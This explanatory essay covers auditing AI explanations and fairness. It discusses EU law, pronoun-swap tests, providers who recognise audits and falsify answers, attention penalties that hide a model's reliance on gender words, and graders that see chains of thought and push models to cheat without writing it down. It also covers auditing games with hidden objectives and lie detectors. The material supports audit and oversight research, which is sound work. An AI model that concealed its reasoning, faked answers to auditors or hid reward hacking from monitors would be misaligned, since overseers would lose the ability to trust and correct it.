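European law gives people a right to an explanation, but it doesn't require the provider to prove that the explanation is faithful. Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, people significantly affected by certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems can ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The original Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but the National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment has moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, so the right may have little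 practical effect before then. The General Data Protection Regulation has applied since 2018. In its judgment C-203/22 of 27 February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled that under this regulation a company that makes automated decisions must explain, in an intelligible form, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to a person's data. A complex formula is not enough, but telling the person how different data would have changed the result may be. If the company claims trade secrets, it must show the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. An invented explanation would not meet the "actually applied" requirement, but neither the Act nor the judgment prescribes a test of faithfulness, and a cherry-picked counterfactual could appear to meet the Court's standard.

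### Swapping the pronouns

Explanations are easier to check when an auditor has many of them, along with the decisions they explain. In *Deceptive AI Explanations*, Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020) trained 35 models on a provider's reported decisions. They compared the provider's explanations with those for their own models and treated unusually large differences as suspicious. This worked well when the provider had distorted the explanations strongly, but it failed for weaker distortions. It also requires a good guess about what kind of model the provider uses.

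They also prove a simpler result. If an explanation gives certain words no importance, but swapping one of these words for another changes the decision, the explanation is false. The swap must have caused the new decision, because it is the only change to the input. They point out that the available data may not contain two such inputs. An auditor with query access can create them.

For the biography model, the auditor changes "Ms. X practices medicine in Memphis, TN" to "Mr. X practices medicine in Memphis, TN", along with any pronouns in the rest of the text, and submits both versions. If the model always gives the same answer to the same text, one changed prediction proves that the gender words matter for that biography. The number of changed predictions shows how often they matter.

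Pruthi and colleagues' accuracy figures can be used to roughly predict the result for their manipulated BiLSTM, which was right 96.4% of the time. If a filter changed all female gender words to male ones before the model read them, the model could no longer use gender words to tell women from men. Its accuracy should then not exceed about 95.0%, the best that Pruthi and colleagues achieved without these words. The filter changes only women's biographies, so to lower accuracy by at least 1.4 percentage points, it must change the predictions for women's biographies that make up at least 1.4% of all biographies.

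The same argument with a filter that rewrites male words as female ones gives another 1.4%, for men. Swapping the gender words should therefore change at least 2.8% of the predictions, or about 140 of the 5,037 test biographies. If the best possible accuracy without gender words is 95.8%, which Habacker and colleagues' BERT reached, the minimum falls to about 60 biographies. Either number would clearly contradict a heatmap that gives gender words 0.08% of the attention.

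Swapping the pronouns in the text catches manipulated attention because every route from a pronoun to the prediction starts at that word, so the auditor doesn't need to know which route the model uses.

If the prediction changes for none of n randomly chosen biographies, the auditor can be 95% confident that it would change for fewer than about 3/n of all such biographies. This limit is 1% for 300 biographies and 0.06% for 5,037. Comparing the results with those of neutral edits is useful, because a fragile model may change its prediction after almost any edit. It also helps to record whether the model predicts "surgeon" more often for the male versions.

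Even a large test covers only the words the auditor swapped. A model that ignores pronouns may still infer gender from a first name or from words such as "husband" and "women". If "Mark" stays in the text, changing "he" to "she" might not change the prediction, even if the model would have used "he" in a biography without a name. The auditor can swap names too, but no list will include every clue. If no predictions change, the swaps had no effect on the tested biographies, but the model may still use gender.

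More thorough editing can also produce unrealistic text. The English word "her" corresponds to "his" in "her patients" but to "him" in "they hired her", so a simple replacement program makes grammatical mistakes. Other details about the person may no longer fit the new gender. The model's answer to such a text may be weak evidence of how it treats real people, and a scaffolded classifier could recognise the text as artificial.

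### Providers who recognise the test

Even if the altered text is grammatically perfect, a provider can recognise a pronoun test because the same biography arrives twice with only a few words changed. The provider's software could store recent queries and repeat its first answer for any near copy, so swapping the pronouns would never change the prediction, however biased the model was.

The auditor can avoid this by sending only one version of each biography, chosen at random, and comparing how often the male and female versions lead to "surgeon". This makes the test much less sensitive, because the two sets of biographies also differ by chance. With 5,037 biographies, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.3 percentage points. An effect of 2.8 points would barely be detectable, whereas 140 changed predictions in matched pairs would leave no doubt.

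Companies have taken advantage of knowing what regulators look for. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) recounts a Reuters report about Meta's public library of advertisements. Meta monitored the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to search for scam advertisements. It then ran the same searches and deleted what turned up in Japan, so the regulators saw fewer scams than they otherwise would have.

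A provider who knows which answers belong to a fairness audit needs to falsify very few of them. Suppose that the auditor accepts a gap of up to ε between two groups. One false answer changes the gap by at most 1/n, where n is the size of the smaller group in the audit, so the provider has to falsify at least

(true gap − ε) · n

answers. In an audit of 200 men and 200 women, hiding an excess of 0.01 takes just two false answers.

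### Concealing which answers count

Godinot and colleagues propose a protocol in which the provider can't tell which answers the auditor will use. The two sides first agree on a large set of candidate cases. The provider answers all of them and sends the auditor a cryptographic code that would reveal any later change to the answers. The auditor then picks a random subset of the cases and retrieves the answers to them by private information retrieval, a technique for reading entries in a database without revealing to its owner which ones were read.

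To catch false answers, the auditor includes some canaries, which are cases whose true answers the auditor already knows, for example from ordinary use of the provider's public service. If the provider has falsified m of N answers, k canaries reveal this with probability

1 − (1 − q · m/N)ᵏ,

where q is the probability that the provider doesn't recognise a canary.

The protocol assumes that the regulator can force the provider to take part and that the candidate cases are representative of real ones. In return, it allows for a powerful opponent, who can falsify any answer without retraining the model. In the experiments, the provider wanted to hide half of its gap with an 80% chance of passing, and the candidate set was twice as large as the audit. These are some of the results with 50 canaries:

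| Dataset and groups | False answers, ordinary audit | False answers, concealed audit | Chance of detection, ordinary audit | Chance of detection, concealed audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| COMPAS, gender | 20 | 79 | 44% | 68% |
| Credit card default, gender | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech, language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The advantage is probably smaller than the table suggests. Godinot and colleagues prove that a certain number of false answers is enough to pass with the desired probability, but they don't prove that the provider needs that many. In these examples, the formula's safety margin is larger than the permitted gap, so the provider is assumed to remove the gap from the candidate set entirely.

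A less cautious provider could give fewer false answers and so lower its chance of being detected. For race in COMPAS, reducing the gap only to the permitted level would take about 78 false answers among 2,778. That is 2.8% of the answers, the same share as in the ordinary audit, so the chance of detection would also be 68%. The provider would then have a roughly even chance of passing. By a rough calculation, about 95 false answers should be enough for an 80% chance of passing, and the chance of detection would then be about 75% rather than 90%.

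Retrieving one answer from a 128 KiB database, which can hold about a million yes-or-no answers, takes about a millisecond and 8 KiB of data. With an 8 GiB database, it takes 3.6 seconds and 2.4 MiB. Answering every candidate case is a larger burden than retrieval, and it falls on the provider. The auditor still has to find canaries. When one group is very small, as in the hate speech data, even 50 canaries are nearly useless because the provider has to falsify so few answers.

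The protocol also doesn't hide the candidate cases from the provider. If the auditor put both versions of each biography in the candidate set, the provider could recognize the pairs and give them matching answers. A pronoun test in this protocol should therefore still include only one version of each biography.

### Changing the model after the audit

A provider can also answer an audit truthfully and make its model unfair afterwards. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much a provider can increase its model's fairness gap this way. They assume that the provider must keep the answers the auditor has seen but can change all others, and that the model is flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers.

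To increase the gap, the company would approve more people in the favoured group and reject more in the other. Let N be the number of people whose answers it would want to change, meaning the rejected people in the favoured group and the approved people in the other. If the auditor checks B people, the gap can still grow by at least

(N − B) / s,

where s is the size of the larger group. The bound is exact when both groups are equally large. It holds even if the auditor chooses the best possible people to check.

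Suppose a bank approves 60% of 1,000 men and 50% of 1,000 women. It wants to change its answers for the 400 rejected men and the 500 approved women, so N is 900. If the auditor checks 400 of these 900 people, the bank can still change the other 500 answers and increase the gap in approval rates from 0.1 to 0.6. If the auditor picks 400 applicants at random, only about 180 will be among the 900, and the gap can grow to about 0.82. To prevent any increase, the auditor would have to check all 900, almost half of the applicants.

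An audit usually also has to estimate the current gap correctly, which conflicts with checking only the people whose answers the bank wants to change. Verma and colleagues show that this requirement gives a company more freedom. Suppose the auditor checks 200 men and 200 women and wants the gap among them to be within 0.05 of the true gap. Then at most 230 of the 400 can be people whose answers the bank wants to change, and the gap can grow by 0.67.

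These are worst cases, and a real company can't always change its model so precisely. When Verma and colleagues tried this with logistic regression and neural networks, the gap grew less than the theoretical maximum. Larger audits reduced the growth but did not eliminate it.

Concealing which answers the auditor retrieved might also help here, because the company would have to leave its answers to all the candidate cases unchanged to be sure of passing a later check. Neither paper tests this combination, and the company could still treat people outside the candidate set differently. The more direct remedy is to keep auditing the decisions that real people receive. Godinot and colleagues mention a cryptographic scheme by Franzese and colleagues (2025), *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness*, that verifies fairness on the data a system receives in use.

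### What access to the model adds

An auditor who has the weights can run the model in private. The provider doesn't see the inputs and can't alter the outputs, so the auditor can submit both versions of every biography without the provider recognising the test. For a similar reason, Schneider and colleagues recommend laws that guarantee auditors access to the actual model.

Companies often resist giving auditors full access to a model because they want to protect trade secrets. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, studied what auditors gain from partial access, in which the provider reports some of the model's internal values. They trained neural networks to act as auditors and varied the networks' level of access to the model, number of queries and size.

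In one task, the developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The dishonest answer always had the opposite class but similar confidence, so it looked plausible. Goyal and colleagues measured detection by AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a random dishonest answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

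With only the predictions, the AUROC stayed at about 0.50, however many queries the detector had. On average, it rose by 0.08 when the detector also had the model's raw score, and by another 0.06 with the last hidden layer. The middle layer added almost nothing, and the first layer added 0.05. The AUROC with all of these was about 0.7, which is useful but far from reliable. With this extra access, more queries helped up to about 100 per model.

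The developer in this experiment reported genuine internal values, but for the wrong input. A provider might also invent the values. Goyal and colleagues expect this to be harder than falsifying a prediction, but they did not test it. Their models were also very small, with five input features. An auditor with the actual weights would not need a detector for this kind of deception, because they could run the model on the query and see the right answer.

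Internal values were much less useful for estimating a fairness gap. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditing network was reasonably large, while more internal access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap depends only on the model's outputs. If the provider reports those outputs honestly, a regulator measuring the gap may do better to negotiate for more queries than for internal access.

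Detectors trained on one kind of deception may also fail on another. When Goyal and colleagues trained detectors to recognise lies by large language models, the average AUROC with full access was 0.99 for the kind of lie used in training but 0.67 for new kinds. An auditor who trains a detector on known ways to manipulate explanations could similarly miss a new one.

In practice, outside investigators may get much less than access to the model's weights. Goyal and colleagues describe the investigation after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

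Even complete weights only describe the model that the provider hands over. The provider may use a different model for real decisions, or add software that changes some of the model's answers. A scaffolded classifier would escape detection if the provider handed over only its harmless part. The auditor therefore has to compare the supplied model's answers with decisions made about real people.

The training code and data can reveal manipulation that is hard to see in the weights. A penalty on attention appears in the code as an extra term in the loss and a list of gender words. The data would show that someone had removed nine out of ten female surgeons. If the provider has left the penalty out of the code, the auditor can retrain the model and check whether the new one also gives gender words so little attention. Goyal and colleagues did not test this level of access, but they cite an auditing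 game in which a team with the weights and training data found a model's hidden objective, while a team limited to queries did not.

Retraining can't expose a provider who trained the model many times and kept the version with the most convenient explanations. Both attention weights and counterfactual explanations can vary considerably between random seeds. The code would contain no penalty, and the auditor could reproduce the chosen model exactly from its seed. Only a record of all the training runs, which the provider keeps, would show that the provider had other versions to choose from.

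## Misleading explanations that arise from training without intent to deceive

A penalty on attention to gender words changes a network in the same way whether the developer wants to fool a regulator or to make the model fairer. The experiments on attention, LIME and SHAP mostly show how a developer can mislead on purpose. But developers who want to correct a model also penalise explanations that look wrong, and the penalty may hide the problem without fixing it. More speculatively, a model could learn to hide what drives its outputs without anyone asking for it.

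Some explanations mislead even after ordinary training. In experiments by Pruthi and colleagues, gender words raised the unmanipulated BiLSTM's accuracy on the surgeon task by 3.1 percentage points and received 50.3% of its attention. The ranks and percentiles in the recommendation letters raised accuracy by a similar 2.8 points but received only 4.9%. Gender words make up about four times as large a share of their text, which is not enough to explain a tenfold difference in attention. Someone comparing the two attention heatmaps would wrongly conclude that the ranks mattered far less to accuracy than the gender words.

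### Penalising explanations in good faith

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) is about correcting models that predict well for bad reasons. One example is a model that predicted whether pneumonia patients would return to hospital. It had learned that asthma lowers the risk, because the asthma patients in its training data had received better care. A doctor who sees this in an explanation can flag that asthma should not lower the risk, but the explanation tool offers no way to change the model.

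Ross and colleagues let the expert's marks change the training. Their network minimizes

prediction loss + λ₁ Σ (A·g)² + λ₂ Σ θ².

Here g is the derivative of Σₖ log ŷₖ, the sum of the log-probabilities of all classes, with respect to one input value. A is 1 if an expert has marked that value as irrelevant for that example and 0 otherwise. The middle term penalizes the explanation, and it grows when a small change to a marked value would change the output a lot. The last term keeps the network's parameters θ small.

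The choice of log-probabilities matters because a network could shrink a penalty on the derivative of a probability just by becoming more confident. With two classes, let p be the probability of one class and s the score from which the network computes it. The derivative of p is p(1 − p) times the derivative of s, and at p = 0.99 this factor is 0.0099, about 25 times smaller than at p = 0.5. Ross and colleagues instead penalise the derivative of the summed log-probabilities, which is 1 − 2p times the derivative of s. That factor is close to 1 in size for a confident prediction. It is zero at p = 0.5, so the penalty misses undecided examples, but a trained network usually has few of these. Ross and colleagues report only that this version performed best in practice.

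Their method rests on the stated assumption that if an explanation faithfully describes a model's behaviour, constraining the explanation should also change the behaviour. They describe input gradients as necessarily faithful, which is true in the narrow sense that the gradient is the real slope of the function at that point. Later attacks by Wang, Anders and their colleagues showed how little this slope may reveal about how the model's output changes when a feature changes by a realistic amount. Dimanov and colleagues used much the same kind of penalty to hide a protected feature.

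### Experiments where the reliance disappeared

After training, Ross and colleagues looked at the gradients again and also ran a behavioural test, in which they changed the unwanted feature in the test data.

For one experiment they added a small grey square to a random corner of each image in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In the training images the shade of the square revealed the digit. It was 255 − 25y for the digit y, so every 3 had a square of shade 180. In the test images the shades were random. An ordinary network classified 99.6% of the training images correctly but only 55% of the test images. When the same network was trained and tested on digits without squares, it got 98% of the training images and 96% of the test images right.

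With the penalty on the squares, test accuracy returned to the level of the network trained without them. If the network had still relied heavily on the squares, their random shades would have lowered its accuracy, whatever its gradients were. So the penalty removed all or nearly all of the reliance in this case.

Another experiment combined four measurements of iris flowers with 30 measurements from a breast cancer dataset, so that either group could help predict the class. Ordinary networks averaged 92% accuracy, which fell to 81% when the flower measurements were removed from the test data. Networks trained with a penalty for relying on the flower measurements were almost equally accurate with and without them.

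This dataset also provides an example of an explanation that is incomplete without any intent to deceive. The only important feature LIME found in the ordinary network came from the cancer data, although the loss of 11 percentage points shows that the network depended on the flower data. Varying how LIME altered the records didn't help. Ross and colleagues think tables of continuous values may be an unusually bad case for LIME.

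### Why a similar penalty can leave the reliance in place

The loss itself gives no reason to prefer a model that has stopped using a feature over one that uses it invisibly. Suppose that a classifier for the surgeon task has a prediction loss of 0.10 if it uses gender words and 0.15 if it doesn't. With the attention penalty at λ = 0.1, three possible models compare as follows:

| Model | Prediction loss | Penalty | Total |
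|---|---|---|---|
| Uses gender words, attention weight 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.069 | 0.169 |
| Doesn't use gender words | 0.15 | 0 | 0.150 |
| Uses gender words, attention weight 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.101 |

As long as the feature improves predictions, the third model, which hides its use of the feature, has the lowest total. The second model, which the developer hopes the penalty will produce, has a lower total than the first but a higher one than the third. Training therefore removes the reliance only if it can't reach the hidden solution, if hiding has some other disadvantage, or if the feature adds almost nothing to what the other features supply.

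The film reviews in Pruthi and colleagues' experiments show how much depends on the network. Accuracy above 50% had to come from the review, every word of which was under the penalty. With the stronger penalty, λ = 1, the networks ended up in very different places:

| Model | Accuracy without the review | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy with the penalty | Attention mass with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
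| Single-word | 48.9% | 70.7% | 48.4% | 8.7% |
| BiLSTM | 49.1% | 76.9% | 61.0% | 0.07% |
| BERT | 50.4% | 90.8% | 90.6% | below 0.001% |

BERT kept nearly all the benefit of reading the review, the BiLSTM kept about 43% of it, and the single-word model kept none. Yet the single-word model gave the review by far the most attention. A developer who judged the models by their attention would rank them in the wrong order.

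BERT and the BiLSTM could move information to places that the penalty didn't cover. The single-word model could only enlarge the vectors of the penalised words. That worked in the gender task, where it only had to enlarge the vectors of a handful of pronouns, and its accuracy was still 99.2% at λ = 1. But a review can contain any of thousands of words, many of which occur only a few times in the 6,920 training examples, so the model may have had too few examples to learn a large vector for each.

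A hidden solution also existed for the digits with grey squares. The network's output could have been flat around each of the ten shades and jumped between one shade and the next. Its gradient would then have been zero on every training image, and it could still have read the digit off the square. Training didn't find this solution, probably for a combination of reasons. The pen strokes alone were enough for 98% accuracy on the training images, so using the squares could improve accuracy only slightly. The network was also small, with hidden layers of 50 and 30 units, and steep jumps need large parameters, which the last term of the loss penalizes.

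The availability of other features seems to matter a lot. Ross and colleagues also trained a series of networks, penalising each new one for the gradients that had been largest in the earlier ones. On the digits, accuracy returned to normal after the first repetition. By the last repetition, the networks were starting to use the grey squares again in some cases, presumably because the penalty by then covered so much of the digit.

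### Which measurements tell the two outcomes apart

A low gradient or attention weight on a feature can't show whether the penalty stopped the model from relying on that feature, because training pushes the number down either way. To find out, the developer has to change the feature in the test data, as Ross and colleagues did, and count how many predictions change.

The reliance may also have weakened without disappearing. In another experiment by Ross and colleagues, a network could classify small coloured images by their corners or by three pixels in the top row. As they strengthened the penalty on the corners, the network used a mixture of both rules over a wide range of penalty strengths. A developer who checks only whether the explanation has improved could easily stop increasing the penalty within this range.

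Ordinary model selection makes the problem worse. Developers usually choose settings by accuracy on held-out data, but Ross and colleagues warn that this is unreliable when those data contain the same misleading pattern as the training data. If the held-out digits had informative squares, a network that still used the squares would score higher than one that had learned to ignore them. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty and the prediction loss are about equally large, which is where their test accuracy peaked. If λ₁ is much larger, the network stops learning the task and only guesses.

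A developer who sincerely wanted an accurate and unbiased model might well use the same selection rule as Pruthi and colleagues, choosing the sufficiently accurate version with the least attention on gender words. At λ = 1, the BiLSTM for the surgeon task reached 96.7% accuracy, slightly above the ordinary model's 96.4%, with less than 0.01% of its attention on gender words. This would look like a complete success, but the high accuracy is a warning sign, because a BiLSTM trained without the gender words reached only 93.3%.

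When the unwanted feature is a short list of words, deleting them before training is safer than penalising attention to them, although the model may still find substitutes. Ross and colleagues prefer a soft penalty because experts' marks may be imprecise, in which case deletion would remove useful information. That is a good reason when the marks cover pixels in an image, but a weaker one for words such as "he" and "she", which can be marked exactly.

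Researchers have also trained attention for reasons unrelated to bias. Pruthi and colleagues mention projects that tried to improve predictions by guiding attention towards known word alignments in translation, or towards the words that people's eyes rest on. Such a model may well predict better, but its attention will look sensible partly because researchers trained it to, so this is weaker evidence of how the model works.

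### Rewarding models for how their reasoning looks

Current language models often write out their reasoning step by step before they answer. Developers read this text, called a chain of thought, or have another model read it, to look for signs of bad behaviour. Unlike an attention map, a chain of thought contains written steps that the model can use to work out its answer, but training can influence it in a similar way.

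In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's outputs and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Suppose a model writes that it will cheat on a programming task and then does so. If the grader sees this reasoning and lowers the score, the model can score better by not cheating or by cheating without writing it down. If cheating makes the task easier to complete, cheating without writing it down scores best, as the hidden version did in the table for gender words.

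OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about the risks, like those used in other safety-critical industries. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, the accompanying guidelines say that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning and should penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. Graders following both rules would penalise cheating without penalising the reasoning that reveals it.

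This removes only the direct pressure. The same network produces the reasoning and the answer, so training it to give answers that look harmless could also change its written reasoning. The guidelines also don't cover models in use.

Developers can also expose the reasoning to a grader by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes several such incidents at Anthropic. In the largest, a technical error exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward function during Claude Mythos's training. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error exposed far fewer chains of thought in Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training.

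These incidents show that a company can unintentionally put its models under pressure to conceal their reasoning, in which case an auditor would find no deliberate penalty in the training code. The reward function's access to the reasoning doesn't by itself show that these models learned to conceal anything. That would depend on whether, and how often, the function penalised the content of the reasoning.

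As with gradient penalties, the remedy is for the developer to measure the result instead of trusting the method. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company now evaluates, during training and before deployment, how reliably monitors can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

### Deception by the model itself

The attention experiments show that gradient descent can find parameters that make a network's explanation hide its continued reliance on certain words, when the loss contains a term that rewards this. They don't show that a model would develop a misleading explanation without such a term. If anything, the unmanipulated models suggest otherwise. The ordinary BiLSTM gave the gender words a large share of its attention, so its reliance on them was visible.

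The classifiers' lack of intent to deceive is only weak reassurance about more capable systems. The classifiers received only biographies, so they had no information about auditors and nothing to gain from misleading one. A language model may have been trained on text about audits and may be able to recognise one. Whether it would then behave deceptively depends on its goals and training, so an experiment with an attention penalty on a small classifier cannot answer that question.

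Being right for the wrong reason is also different from deception. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a program trained on a game in which it had to collect a coin. The coin was always at the right end of the level during training, and the program learned to run to the right. This involved no concealment, and moving the coin is enough to reveal the mistake, much as random shades revealed the use of the grey squares.

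More relevant evidence comes from studies that start with a model known to contain something hidden. Goyal and colleagues cite an auditing game in which only the team with the weights and training data found the hidden objective. This is evidence about what auditors need, but not evidence that models acquire hidden objectives on their own, because the organisers must know the objective in advance to judge who has found it.

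Goyal and colleagues tested lie detection on four language models with between 24 and 72 billion parameters. Access to one hidden layer gave most of the improvement in detection, and access to further layers added little. More access did not always help with kinds of lies that the detector hadn't been trained on. They also cite an earlier comparison in which detectors that used a model's internal values were only slightly better than those that used its text. So an auditor who suspects the model itself can't rely on internal access to determine whether the suspicion is correct.

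In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) expect models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they grow more capable.

### The size of the models in the attention experiments

The largest model that Pruthi and colleagues manipulated was the base version of BERT, which has 144 attention heads and about 110 million parameters. The network that Ross and colleagues trained on the digits had only about 41,000 parameters. A LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters has 1,600 heads and is more than a hundred times the size of BERT base. Claims that an attention penalty would work the same way on a current large language model are therefore extrapolations from much smaller models.

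There is some reason to expect that the penalty would work on a larger model. On the film reviews, only the most capable network, BERT, kept its accuracy under the penalty, and a larger model has more places to store information about a pronoun. But BERT also had the advantage that the penalty covered only its last layer. Penalising all 1,600 heads of a larger model would be a harder test. In a model that generates text, the penalty would also have to work on every word of the answer.
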